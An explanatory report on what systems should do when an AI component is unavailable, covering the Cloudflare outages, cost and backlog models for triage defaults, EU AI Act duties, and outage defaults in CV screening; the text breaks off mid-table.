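# Failsafe defaults for AI in high-stakes decisions: what should happen when the model is unavailable

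## What an AI system can do when it has no answer to give

A failsafe default is what a system is designed to do when its AI component gives no usable answer. If the component screens job applications, sorts patients by urgency or steers a vehicle, someone has to decide in advance what happens to the applicant, patient or passenger when the model is unavailable. A person or a simpler rule can make the decision instead, or the decision can wait. Engineers have worked on similar choices since the days of steam railways. If the designers of an AI system don't choose a default, the software will still do something, which may not be what they want.

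On 18 November 2025, a machine-learning model failed at Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for a great many websites. The model scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and site owners use the scores to decide whom to let in. Cloudflare (2025) reported the same day that a change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file listing the traits the model uses. This pushed the file past the software's limit of 200 traits, and the scoring module failed. The company was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions reacted differently. The new version returned an error page for any traffic that depended on the bot module. The old version showed no error and gave every request a score of zero, so sites with rules against bots will have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

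Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. For part of that time, engineers wrongly suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. This happened because every five minutes either a good or a bad version of the file went out.

Nobody had planned either reaction. A second failure on 5 December 2025 cut off 28 percent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). In May 2026 Cloudflare traced both failures to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. The company has since reviewed its failure cases one by one. If the software cannot read the bot model's file, it now keeps using the last good version. If there is no good version, it lets the traffic through, because weaker protection is better for Cloudflare's customers than a website that is down.

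### How a model becomes unavailable

A model is unavailable whenever it gives no usable output. Outages are the most obvious cause, and they have become common. Ookla, a firm that measures network performance, counted six days of major disruption on leading AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counts a day if user reports exceed ten times the service's normal volume, so the figure reflects how many people noticed a fault and is a poor measure of how long it lasted.

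A model can also answer too late, which programmers call a timeout. On 3 September 2026 several Claude models slowed sharply at 15:23 Slovenian time, and Anthropic had a fix in place at 18:16, according to Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). A program that stops waiting for a reply after ten seconds can't distinguish a slow model from an unavailable one. A machine that moves may need a far shorter limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots, points out that a correct command can be unsafe if the robot carries it out too late.

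Some models become permanently unavailable because the vendor retires a version or the buyer drops the tool. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes health systems that have dropped AI products, including the AI fall cameras at Renown. Nobody is repairing a withdrawn model, so a default meant for a short outage can become the permanent procedure.

Operators may also shut off a model because it is misbehaving. After the November outage, Cloudflare set out to build more "kill switches" that disable a feature across its whole network. Such a switch depends on a decent default, because operators are likely to hesitate if they know that shutting off the model will halt the entire service.

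Finally, the model may be running normally but unable to produce an answer for a particular case, such as a blurred scan or a file it cannot open. These cases may be more common in some groups than in others. If one group's scans are blurred more often, the default will apply to that group more often, and a poor default will disproportionately harm them.

In all these situations, something has to detect that the answer is missing before any default can begin. A silent failure leaves users believing the component still works, as with the zeros from Cloudflare's old software. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that is harder to detect, in which the system stays up and returns valid-looking responses while their quality falls. Ordinary checks on speed and error rates can miss this entirely. The paper reviews 94 sources,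 of which 78 present a monitoring approach or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluate monitoring in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation. This leaves little evidence on how often monitoring would trigger a default when it should.

### Six defaults

Designers have six basic options for what happens once a missing answer is detected. The table shows them for a clinic where an AI tool sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine.

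| Default | What the system does | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Sends each unassessed case to a person for decision | A nurse reads every message |
| Unavailability warning | Tells users that no AI assessment exists | "Not assessed" appears where the urgency label normally stands |
| Substitute method | Decides by a rule, a random choice or a second model | A keyword list picks out messages that mention chest pain |
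| Hold | Keeps cases until the check works again or a person decides | Messages wait unsorted |
| Pass | Lets cases through as if the check had found nothing | Every message joins the routine pile |
| Stop | Ends the whole operation | The clinic closes the message service and asks patients to phone |

When a check breaks, it "fails open" if it lets cases through and "fails closed" if it blocks or holds them. Stopping goes further than holding because it ends the activity as well as the decisions within it. A system that stops should end up in a safe state, one in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm.

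Designers can combine these options. A warning alone doesn't determine what happens next, but it works well with most of the other options. Without one, a pass easily becomes a silent failure, because staff who see no urgent flag will assume that the tool looked and found nothing urgent. Designers can also put defaults in sequence, as Cloudflare now does by falling back to its old file first and letting traffic through if that fails.

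### From train brakes to software

The idea of a fail-safe comes from safety engineering, and an early example comes from the railways. On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a gradient near Armagh in Ireland. It had brakes on every carriage, but they gripped only while the engine maintained a vacuum in the connecting pipe. The crew decided to split the train and take the front part ahead. When they broke the connection, the brakes on the ten rear vehicles released, leaving only a handbrake and some stones under the wheels to hold them. The rear part ran back down the hill into the following train, and 80 people died. Railway inspectors had for years been urging companies to adopt automatic brakes, which were held off by a vacuum or compressed air and so came on if the pipe broke.

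The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* empowered the Board of Trade to order such brakes on passenger trains. The brake had to be "self-applying in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action". The Act did not use the word "fail-safe", and the concept stayed loose for a long time. Peacock (1968), in *Fail-safe provisions in braking and application to A.P.T*, a British Rail research report, observed that railway brakes had always had a large element of fail-safe but that nobody had precisely defined it. (The EU's AI Act also speaks of fail-safe plans.)

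The brake works as a fail-safe because a stopped train is safe, but this is true only under certain conditions. On the line at Armagh, trains left at timed intervals and station staff could not tell whether the track ahead was clear, so a stopped train was in the way of the next one.

Computer security took up the term in the 1970s for access to information. The principle, which the blog Shostack + Friends (2005) reprinted, is that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly permits it. Much of the argument is that wrong refusals tend to be easier to notice than wrong permissions. When a system wrongly refuses someone, that person complains and somebody fixes the fault, but when it wrongly lets someone in, the error "may go unnoticed in normal use". This counts in favour of failing closed even where one wrong refusal and one wrong permission do equal damage.

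Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, criticizes this argument for assuming that denying access is safe. That was true when the goal of a system was to use information, but it may not hold for other systems. Even with information there are exceptions. If a patient's allergy record stays locked during an emergency, no doctor would consider that safe.

According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, no single response is safe for every robot. An immediate stop may suit an arm bolted to the floor, but it can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may have to retreat slowly or put its load down before stopping, which engineers call a transition to a minimum-risk condition. The survey also recommends different defaults for different functions of the same machine. A robot that loses its connection to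 cloud services should give up the abilities that depend on them but keep running balance and braking locally.

Cloudflare's services also used different defaults during its outage. Its login service sent people to an error page when it could not check their identity, so nobody entered a company's applications unchecked. Its email filter lost a source of data on suspicious senders but kept delivering mail, with weaker spam detection. Both defaults were sensible, since swapping them could have let strangers into company systems and delayed all email to stop some possible spam.

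### Substitutes that fail as well

Amazon's engineers almost never use a substitute method, or fallback, although it can look like the best of the six options because decisions continue at something like normal speed. Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* explains why, mainly through an outage from around 2001. The shop's website had begun to show delivery times beside its products, and each web server kept a local store of these times to reduce the load on the central database. If the local store failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until the local stores all failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which brought down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide, since they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, shoppers would only have seen pages without delivery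 times.

The example is about databases, but an AI system's substitute can have the same problem. It seldom runs, so nobody can be sure that it still works, and when it does run it takes the full load at once. A second model from another company may not help either. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down on the morning of 3 September 2026, which was unusual. According to the times Monitor gives, the faults at Anthropic and OpenAI overlapped for about an hour and a half. Customers who switch automatically from one provider to another could also cause the next overload, much as Amazon's servers did.

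Amazon's remedy is to run the substitute all the time. For example, a service can obtain both answers and choose between them at random, so that a fault in either one shows up during normal operation. The 1889 Act similarly required the brake to be "in regular use in daily working".

Still, Amazon often prefers to return an error and let the calling program try again rather than use a fallback, and this does not work as well for people. The company acknowledges this with the example of an airport whose display boards go dark. Staff have to write the flights on whiteboards, which are hard to read and soon out of date, because passengers still need to find their gates. A clinic is in a similar position because it cannot tell someone with chest pain to try again in an hour.

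### The cost of each default for a triage tool

To compare the options, suppose a tool that sorts cases into urgent and routine is down. Let *p* be the share of cases that are urgent, *M* the cost of treating an urgent case as routine, and *F* the cost of treating a routine case as urgent. A review by a person costs *r*, and reviewers' errors cost an average of *e* per case. A case waits *w* hours for review, at a cost of *D* per hour.

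The pass default treats every case as routine, so it does harm only in urgent cases. A very simple substitute method treats every case as urgent, so it wastes effort only on routine ones. Human review takes the reviewer's time, still leaves some errors and delays the decision. The numbers below are invented: *p* = 0.05, *M* = 1000, *F* = 10, *r* = 5, *e* = 3 and *D* = 1.

| Default | Expected cost per case | With the invented numbers |
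|---|---|---|
| Treat all as routine | *pM* | 50 |
| Treat all as urgent | (1 − *p*)*F* | 9.5 |
| Human review | *r* + *e* + *wD* | 8 + *w* |

Human review has the lowest loss of the three options only while the wait is under 1.5 hours (8 + *w* < 9.5). After that, treating every case as urgent is better. Passing every case produces more than five times the loss of treating every case as urgent, even though 95 percent of cases are routine, because one missed urgent case is as bad as a hundred false alarms.

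The ranking depends heavily on *p*. Treating all cases as urgent costs less than treating all as routine only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*M* + *F*), which here is about 1 percent. If only one case in 200 is urgent, failing open, which treats every case as routine, costs 5 per case. If the reviewers' only errors are missing 6 percent of urgent cases, which would account for *e* = 3 in the original example, *e* falls to 0.3 and even an immediate review costs 5.3. Failing open then has the lowest cost of the three options, though it may still be the wrong choice if the people who bear the cost of *M* never agreed to it.

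### The backlog

The wait *w* depends on how many cases arrive and how fast people work, so designers cannot choose it. During an outage, it changes from minute to minute.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 cases arrive every hour. The AI normally settles 180 and passes the other 20 to reviewers, who can handle 25. When the AI goes down, all 200 go to the reviewers, and the backlog grows by 175 an hour. A newly arrived case faces a wait of 1.5 hours once 37 or 38 cases are ahead of it, and the queue reaches that length after about 13 minutes. From then on the human review default costs more for each new case than treating that case as urgent. After four hours 700 cases are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest first, the last of them will wait 28 hours, at a cost of 36 against 9.5. The reviewers have done nothing wrong in the meantime and have worked at full speed throughout.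 (The operator of a driverless taxi service met a real overload of this sort during a blackout in San Francisco.)

The backlog remains after the AI is repaired. The reviewers again receive 20 new cases an hour and can handle 25, so they can clear five backlog cases an hour. The 700 cases then take 140 hours, nearly six days of round-the-clock work. If the restored AI first settles 90 percent of the backlog, the reviewers need only 14 hours for the remaining 70 cases. An outage plan should therefore specify whether the system keeps the original inputs so that the model can run on them later.

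In general, recovery takes the length of the outage, times the rate at which the backlog grew, divided by the spare capacity afterwards. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* applies this rule to software that stops working for an hour, which needs double its normal capacity to catch up within the next hour. Cloud services can often rent that much, but a hospital cannot hire trained nurses by the minute. A team of reviewers with five spare slots needs 35 hours to recover from each hour of outage. Backlogs can delay recovery in software too. Ten minutes after the main repair at Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts began to overwhelm the company's control panel, which took until about 15:30 to recover.

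The order in which a system clears its backlog also matters. Amazon reports that customers with a backlog usually want fresh data processed first, and old data when there is capacity. That works for sensor readings, which lose value with age and which some systems can discard, but not for patients. With *p* = 0.05, about 35 of the 700 waiting cases are urgent, and taking the newest cases first would leave them at the back of the queue for days.

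The clinic could cap the queue by sending cases to reviewers only while fewer than 37 are waiting and treating the overflow as urgent. This would mainly prevent the 28-hour wait. On the invented numbers, it would lower the hourly cost very little. Even if reviewers took 25 cases an hour with no wait and the other 175 were treated as urgent, the cost would be 1,862.50, compared with 1,900 for treating all 200 as urgent.

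The model leaves a good deal out. It treats *F* as fixed, but if a clinic suddenly handles 190 routine cases an hour as urgent, they will crowd out the real emergencies and *F* will rise. It also treats *e* as fixed, although tired reviewers with a long queue probably make more mistakes. Holding is missing from the comparison because its total depends on how long the outage lasts. With *D* = 1, a two-hour hold comes to only 2 plus the AI's usual errors, but nobody knows at the start that the outage will last two hours. Cloudflare's engineers needed almost three hours just to confirm the cause of their outage.

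The largest omission is that cases in the queue are not equally urgent. *D* is an average. If waiting harms only the urgent 5 percent, an average of 1 an hour means 20 an hour for each of them and nothing for the rest, and the harm may come all at once when a condition turns critical. Only about ten urgent cases arrive each hour, and the reviewers can handle 25, so they could see every urgent patient promptly if they knew which messages to open first. The AI normally identifies those messages, but its replacement could be much less accurate. A crude rule, such as a question about chest pain and breathing on the intake form, would let reviewers see most urgent patients promptly if it caught most of the urgent cases and flagged no more than one message in eight.

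## What EU law requires of a high-risk AI system that stops working

In the European Union, a hospital or software company cannot choose a triage tool's default on cost alone. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on organisations that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems, and several of these concern failures. It requires companies to anticipate failures and reduce the risks, but it mostly leaves the method to them and does not set one default for every system.

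Suppose a hospital emergency department uses an AI tool, first sold in late 2028, to sort arriving patients by urgency. One night in January 2029, the tool stops returning results. Under the original text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*EU AI Act*, 2024), the provider is the company that developed the tool and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the hospital that uses it. They should have done most of what the Act requires of them before that night.

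### Two routes to "high-risk"

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. The product must also need a conformity assessment by an outside body before sale. Annex I covers lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances, among others.

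Article 6(2) classifies AI systems as high-risk if their use is listed in Annex III, which includes filtering job applications, assessing creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. The hospital's tool and a tool that screens CVs are therefore both high-risk, however well they cope with an outage. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but a good default doesn't help a system qualify, because the exemption depends on what the AI contributes to a decision.

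Triage software may well be a medical device too, which would put it on both routes. In that case, the provider follows the assessment procedure in medical device law under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026.

### When a failure makes something a safety component

On the product route, the effect of a failure can decide whether a system is high-risk. Under Article 3(14), a part counts as a safety component if it fulfils a safety function or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

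The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interpret this definition and count "loss of function or availability" as a failure, along with wrong outputs, late answers and performance that drifts over time. Under this reading, an AI system can be a safety component because of the danger an outage would create, even if all its answers have been correct. The danger must be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or purely financial loss is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

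Three of the Commission's examples show how this works.

| AI system | Its purpose | What its failure could cause | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system that stops or slows a robot when a person is in its cell | Preventing injury | The robot hits someone | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel efficiently | Saving energy | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion, if the appliance's design allows it | Yes, if the design allows it |
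| Thermostat that learns a household's routines | Comfort and saving energy | Discomfort and higher bills | No, unless a failure could endanger someone |

A good failsafe default could probably change the answer for the gas appliance. If a simple mechanical valve cut off the gas whenever combustion became unsafe, whatever the AI was doing, the household would lose some heat or hot water when the AI failed, but no one would be in danger. The Commission does not discuss such a valve, but its condition that "the product is designed in a way" that lets a failure cause harm points to this conclusion. The Commission also lists the system's architecture and the effects of its failures as key evidence.

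The valve works because it also protects the household when the AI gives a wrong answer. A default that starts only when the AI stops responding would not be enough, since the Commission counts wrong outputs as failures too. Replacing the valve with a second AI model that monitors the first would not help, because the second model's purpose would be to prevent harm, which would make it a safety component itself. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to back up a complicated model with a simple safeguard. They also have a reason to overrate the safeguard, because the provider is the first to assess its own system. National authorities supervise that assessment and can disagree with it.

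The robot's camera system is there to prevent injury, so it is a safety component whatever the default. Engineers should still make the robot stop if the camera fails. A bad default could, however, turn the thermostat into a safety component. If it switches off the heating in January whenever it loses its connection, a frail person living alone could be in danger. The European Commission notes that some thermostats may count as safety components, depending on their design and foreseeable use, particularly around children and vulnerable people. It would be easier to argue that a thermostat that keeps to a fixed minimum temperature is not one.

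The law has changed since the Commission published these examples. The European Union considered the old definition too vague and feared that it would make too many systems high-risk. It added that a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, which closely follows the Commission's draft. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience or efficiency. But Article 6(1b) still covers any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", so an energy-saving feature can be a safety component if an outage would create that danger. Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although Article 3(14) still does, so a convenience feature whose failure could damage a building but not hurt anyone may no longer count as a safety component.

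The July changes also moved machinery, which includes the robot cell, to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Under the same changes, a thermostat is no longer high-risk if it needs an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference that does not affect health or safety.

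### What is mandatory and what is optional

In EU legislation, "shall" marks a duty and "may" marks a permission. The articles most relevant to a failsafe default, summarized below, contain both.

| Article | Who | Mandatory | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Provider | Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable | Which measures to use |
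| 13, instructions for use | Provider | Describe foreseeable circumstances that may create risks, the oversight measures and the system's expected lifetime | Whether to give outages an entry of their own |
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Enable people to monitor, override and stop the system | How far to go, since each ability is required only "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| 15, robustness | Provider | Make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and take measures to achieve this | Redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans" |
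| 26, use | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk | How to organise staff for oversight |
| 73, incidents | Provider | Report serious incidents within fixed deadlines | Whether to send an incomplete report first |

Of these articles, only Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, and it makes them optional. The provider must take some measures against faults, but it could try to comply just by making the tool fail less often. *Recital 75*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives a little more detail, though recitals explain a law's purpose without creating duties. Under this recital, technical solutions "may include for instance" fail-safe plans, meaning mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when something is wrong. This covers stopping the software but not what happens next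 to waiting patients.

Article 14 has a similar gap. It requires that overseers can interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, after which the system must "come to a halt in a safe state" (full text reprinted in Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). The Act does not define a safe state. Triage software that has halted does no harm by itself, but a patient with a heart attack may still be waiting behind people with sprained ankles. The aim of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the safe state should include the patients' condition, although neither the Act nor the Commission's draft settles this.

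The stop button in Article 14 is for stopping a running system. The hospital's tool has stopped by itself, so another part of the article matters more. The provider must enable overseers to monitor the tool, including with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Nurses cannot do this if the tool fails silently, so a warning that the tool is unavailable is an obvious way to comply, though the Act does not prescribe one.

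Article 9 probably has the most influence on the choice of default. Outages are common enough to be foreseeable, so the provider has to analyse how they would affect patients. It should first remove or reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It would therefore be hard to justify relying on a manual that tells nurses to watch for outages if the provider could easily have put a "not assessed" label on the screen. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information, so it does not make the provider responsible for how many nurses work at night.

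These requirements don't rule out any of the six defaults in advance. A provider could choose to pass every patient as routine, but it would have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, which it almost certainly could not do in an emergency department. The answer is less clear for other uses. A CV tool, for example, might hold applications for two days without much harm, or pass all of them to the next round, and either could be reasonable.

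Article 14 comes closest to setting a fixed default in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera with a list of names. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the rule fails closed when those people are unavailable. It does not cover what should happen when the AI system is unavailable. EU or national law can also waive the double check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

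### The night of the outage

Before its triage tool fails, a hospital should already have put trained people in charge of oversight, and they should follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions tell staff to return to manual triage when the tool is down, Article 26 of the AI Act requires the hospital to take appropriate measures to do so. If the instructions do not mention outages, the Act does not specify what staff should do instead, and the hospital relies on its general duties towards patients.

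Suppose the tool comes back after an outage but labels some patients "routine" without having read their records. The hospital now has reason to think that using the tool may endanger health, so Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority without undue delay. The suspension can last for weeks while the provider looks for the fault. One extra nurse might have been enough for a short outage, but the Act does not require a deployer to have enough staff for a suspension of that length. A hospital with no default for a long outage will be tempted to keep using a tool it no longer trusts.

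An outage is not in itself a serious incident. The definition in AGORA's text depends on the result. An incident or malfunction counts if it leads "directly or indirectly" to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

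The word "indirectly" matters for defaults. If a patient dies at 5 a.m. because the tool failed and the hospital treated everyone as routine, the outage has at least indirectly led to the death. The hospital must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that a causal link exists or is reasonably likely. It has at most 10 days from learning of a death and 15 days in most other cases, but only two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. (If the tool is a medical device, deaths fall under the reporting rules for devices instead, and Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights.)

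If the nurses had noticed the outage at once and sorted everyone correctly, Article 73 would not require a report. A good default therefore protects patients and spares the provider a report. But authorities will hear mainly about defaults that failed, and will learn little about how often triage tools go down or which defaults worked. If a silent failure harms a patient, the hospital may never trace the harm to the failure.

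A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, must generally send the report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead of a national authority. The European Union added this rule in July. It would cover a CV-screening tool from such a company, but it does not cover medical devices or other products under Annex I.

### What each side has to document

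The technical documentation must describe the risk management system, the oversight measures and the tests the provider has carried out. For the triage tool, it should cover the main ways the tool can become unavailable, such as a server failure, a timeout or a patient record it cannot read. For each of these, the provider would need to explain what could happen to patients, which measure it chose and why the remaining risk is acceptable. The instructions for use should give the hospital the information it needs, including how staff can recognise a failure. The provider must also keep a plan for monitoring the tool after sale, and this monitoring should include recording outages.

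If the tool runs on another company's model, Article 25(4) requires the provider and that supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not require the agreement to guarantee a level of availability or notice before the supplier retires a model, but a provider that has promised its customers a working default would be unwise to leave these terms out.

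The deployer has much less to document. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them, and it needs some record of whom it assigned to oversight. Before a public hospital first uses the tool, Article 27 also requires it to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must include the measures the hospital will take if the risks materialise, which is close to an outage plan. Most private employers do not have to make this assessment for a CV-screening tool. Data protection and employment law may require other records, but an employer could comply with the AI Act without writing down what happens to applicants when the tool is unavailable.

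### When the rules apply

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed those for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It left the wording of Articles 9, 13, 14, 15, 26 and 73 unchanged. The new dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, and companies should not count on another extension if technical standards are late again.

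Article 73, on incident reporting, was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026. Its practical effect is doubtful for now because it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed.

A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The recitals apply this exemption to a whole type and model, so the provider can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. If the hospital had bought a model first sold in 2026, the January outage might not have triggered any of the duties above. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

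The Commission may also limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for products under Annex I where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by August 2027. For medical devices, the rules on fail-safe behaviour might then be mainly in device law.

Companies have little guidance on what "as resilient as possible" means in practice. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and even its guidelines on classification are still a draft on its website. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026.

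Harmonised standards would be more useful, because a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One standard has appeared since, EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management under Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The standards for robustness and human oversight are still in development. Outsiders find the work hard to follow. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness in November.

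### Testing whether human oversight works

Even with a standard, it may be difficult to tell whether a provider and deployer comply with Article 14. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing this. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that overseers have had training and that there is a stop button. This is easy, but a hospital could tick every box and still have overseers who miss the tool's mistakes. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override them correctly. This tests oversight directly, but it takes time and expertise, and the results from one hospital may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

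Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Definitions of fairness conflict, and it is hard to measure whether someone is "aware" of their tendency to over-trust a machine. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", particularly if a company justifies its arrangements after the event. Their paper is an argument without an experiment, so it does not show how far checklists and real performance differ.

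An outage should be easier to test than most of this, because everyone can agree whether the tool is running. The hospital could switch it off during a shift, with extra staff standing by, and time how long the nurses take to notice. It could then measure how long patients wait and have a senior doctor check a sample of the nurses' decisions. A checklist would record only that a manual procedure exists. The drill would also show whether anyone can still find the forms, though running it on a quiet night would underestimate the backlog on a busy one.

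## Recruitment: when a CV-screening tool is down

An employer whose CV-screening tool fails usually has more time to react than a hospital whose triage tool fails, because it can often move its deadlines and a delay doesn't endanger anyone's health. But rejected applicants rarely learn why, so a bad default can deny hundreds of people an interview without a single complaint. The AI Act's duties for high-risk recruitment tools do not apply until December 2027. For now, employers mainly have to comply with older data protection and discrimination laws and some newer American ones.

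Suppose a company advertises a job for two weeks and 1,000 people apply, about 70 a day. A tool reads each CV and passes 30 percent of applicants to a telephone interview. After a week, when it has assessed 500 applications, it stops returning scores. Another 500 applications arrive in the second week, and the company's software has to do something with them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

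### CVs that a tool cannot grade

Vendors already have defaults for individual CVs that their tools cannot read. Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, sells a tool called HiredScore that grades candidates from A to D. According to Workday's *FAQ* (2023), HiredScore gives no grade if the candidate uploads no CV or uses an unsupported file format. Workday's *Concept* (2023) explains that recruiters with many candidates can sort by grade to see the most qualified first. A candidate without a grade has no obvious place in that order. If the software lists such candidates last and recruiters stop reading once they have enough people to interview, those candidates are in effect rejected without anyone having decided to reject them.

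Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025) describes a competing product that shows an icon meaning "Candidate could not be graded" where the letter grade would normally appear. This unavailability warning prevents recruiters from mistaking a blank for a low grade, but they still have to decide what to do with the candidate.

A third approach is to assign a default score. When a CV lacks the information needed to evaluate a criterion, greytHR's software gives a score of 50 out of 100 and flags the missing data, according to greytHR's *What happens if a candidate's resume is missing information?* The company calls this score neutral, but its effect depends on the pass mark. If an employer applied the same rule to an outage, every affected applicant would score 50 on every criterion, so all of them would fail if the pass mark were 60 and pass if it were 50.

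Recruiters may also take a while to notice an outage. Workday tells them that new applicants typically appear in HiredScore within 5 to 15 minutes but sometimes take up to 24 hours, and asks them to contact support after that. A recruiter who sees no new applicants one morning has little reason to suspect a fault until the next day. By then, the company in the example has another 70 unassessed applications.

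### Five defaults for the other 500 applicants

The company could reject the 500, pass them all, hold them, filter them by keyword or send them to its recruiters.

| Default | Who is harmed | When the company is likely to notice | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | All 500, including about 150 whom the tool would have passed | Perhaps never, if rejection emails go out automatically | Rules on automated decisions, discrimination law |
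| Pass everyone | Interviewers, and the 350 people the tool rejected in the first week | Within a day or two, as interview lists fill up | Discrimination law |
| Hold | Late applicants, above all those with other offers | When recruiters miss new names or applicants ask for news | Small at first, but a hold that outlasts the vacancy is a rejection |
| Keyword filter | Qualified people whose CVs use different words | Slowly, because the shortlist looks normal | Rules on automated decisions, discrimination law |
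| Send to recruiters | Recruiters, and applicants whose CVs they read in a hurry | Immediately, because the work lands on their desks | Whether the review is genuine, discrimination law |

In recruitment, failing closed means rejecting everyone. Job applicants are much less likely to complain about this than people locked out of a computer system, because they expect many rejections and cannot tell an outage from a considered refusal. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent…* (2026) reports that experts think the small number of lawsuits over AI screening may be partly because applicants don't know it is being used.

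The company could easily reduce this danger by waiting a few days before it sends any rejection, so that staff have time to spot an unusual number of refusals and reverse them. If staff catch the problem only after the emails have gone out, some applicants will already have accepted other jobs or stopped looking.

Passing everyone is unfair to the 350 people whom the tool rejected in the first week, some of whom will be better qualified than many who applied later. It also takes more staff time, because the telephone interviewers would speak to 650 people instead of the usual 300. If a recruiter needs five minutes to read a CV, reading the 500 unassessed ones takes about 42 hours. If the recruiters pass 30 percent, this saves 350 interviews, so reading the CVs takes less staff time overall whenever an interview lasts more than about seven minutes. Passing everyone makes more sense if the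 next stage is an online test that costs almost nothing per person.

A keyword filter is the most tempting substitute because it is fast and produces a shortlist of the usual length. Because the shortlist looks normal, the filter can run for weeks before anyone questions it. A filter that looks for "project management" will drop someone who wrote "ran a team of twelve and delivered the new warehouse on time". The company could test the filter on old applications in advance to see which applicants it drops, since few people will think to do this on the morning of an outage.

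For most employers, a short hold followed by human review is probably best. If the tool comes back within two days, it can assess the waiting CVs in the same way as the earlier ones, and the delay does little harm. If it does not, three recruiters could read all 500 in about two working days. The hold needs an end date because, without one, the waiting CVs tend to go unread until the job has been filled.

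### How an outage can favour men or women

The company's default can discriminate even if its tool does not. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job that was first advertised on a website with mostly male readers. In the first week, the tool assesses 300 men and 200 women and passes 30 percent of each group, or 90 men and 60 women. The remaining 200 men and 300 women apply during the outage.

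| Default for the second week | Men who pass | Women who pass | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
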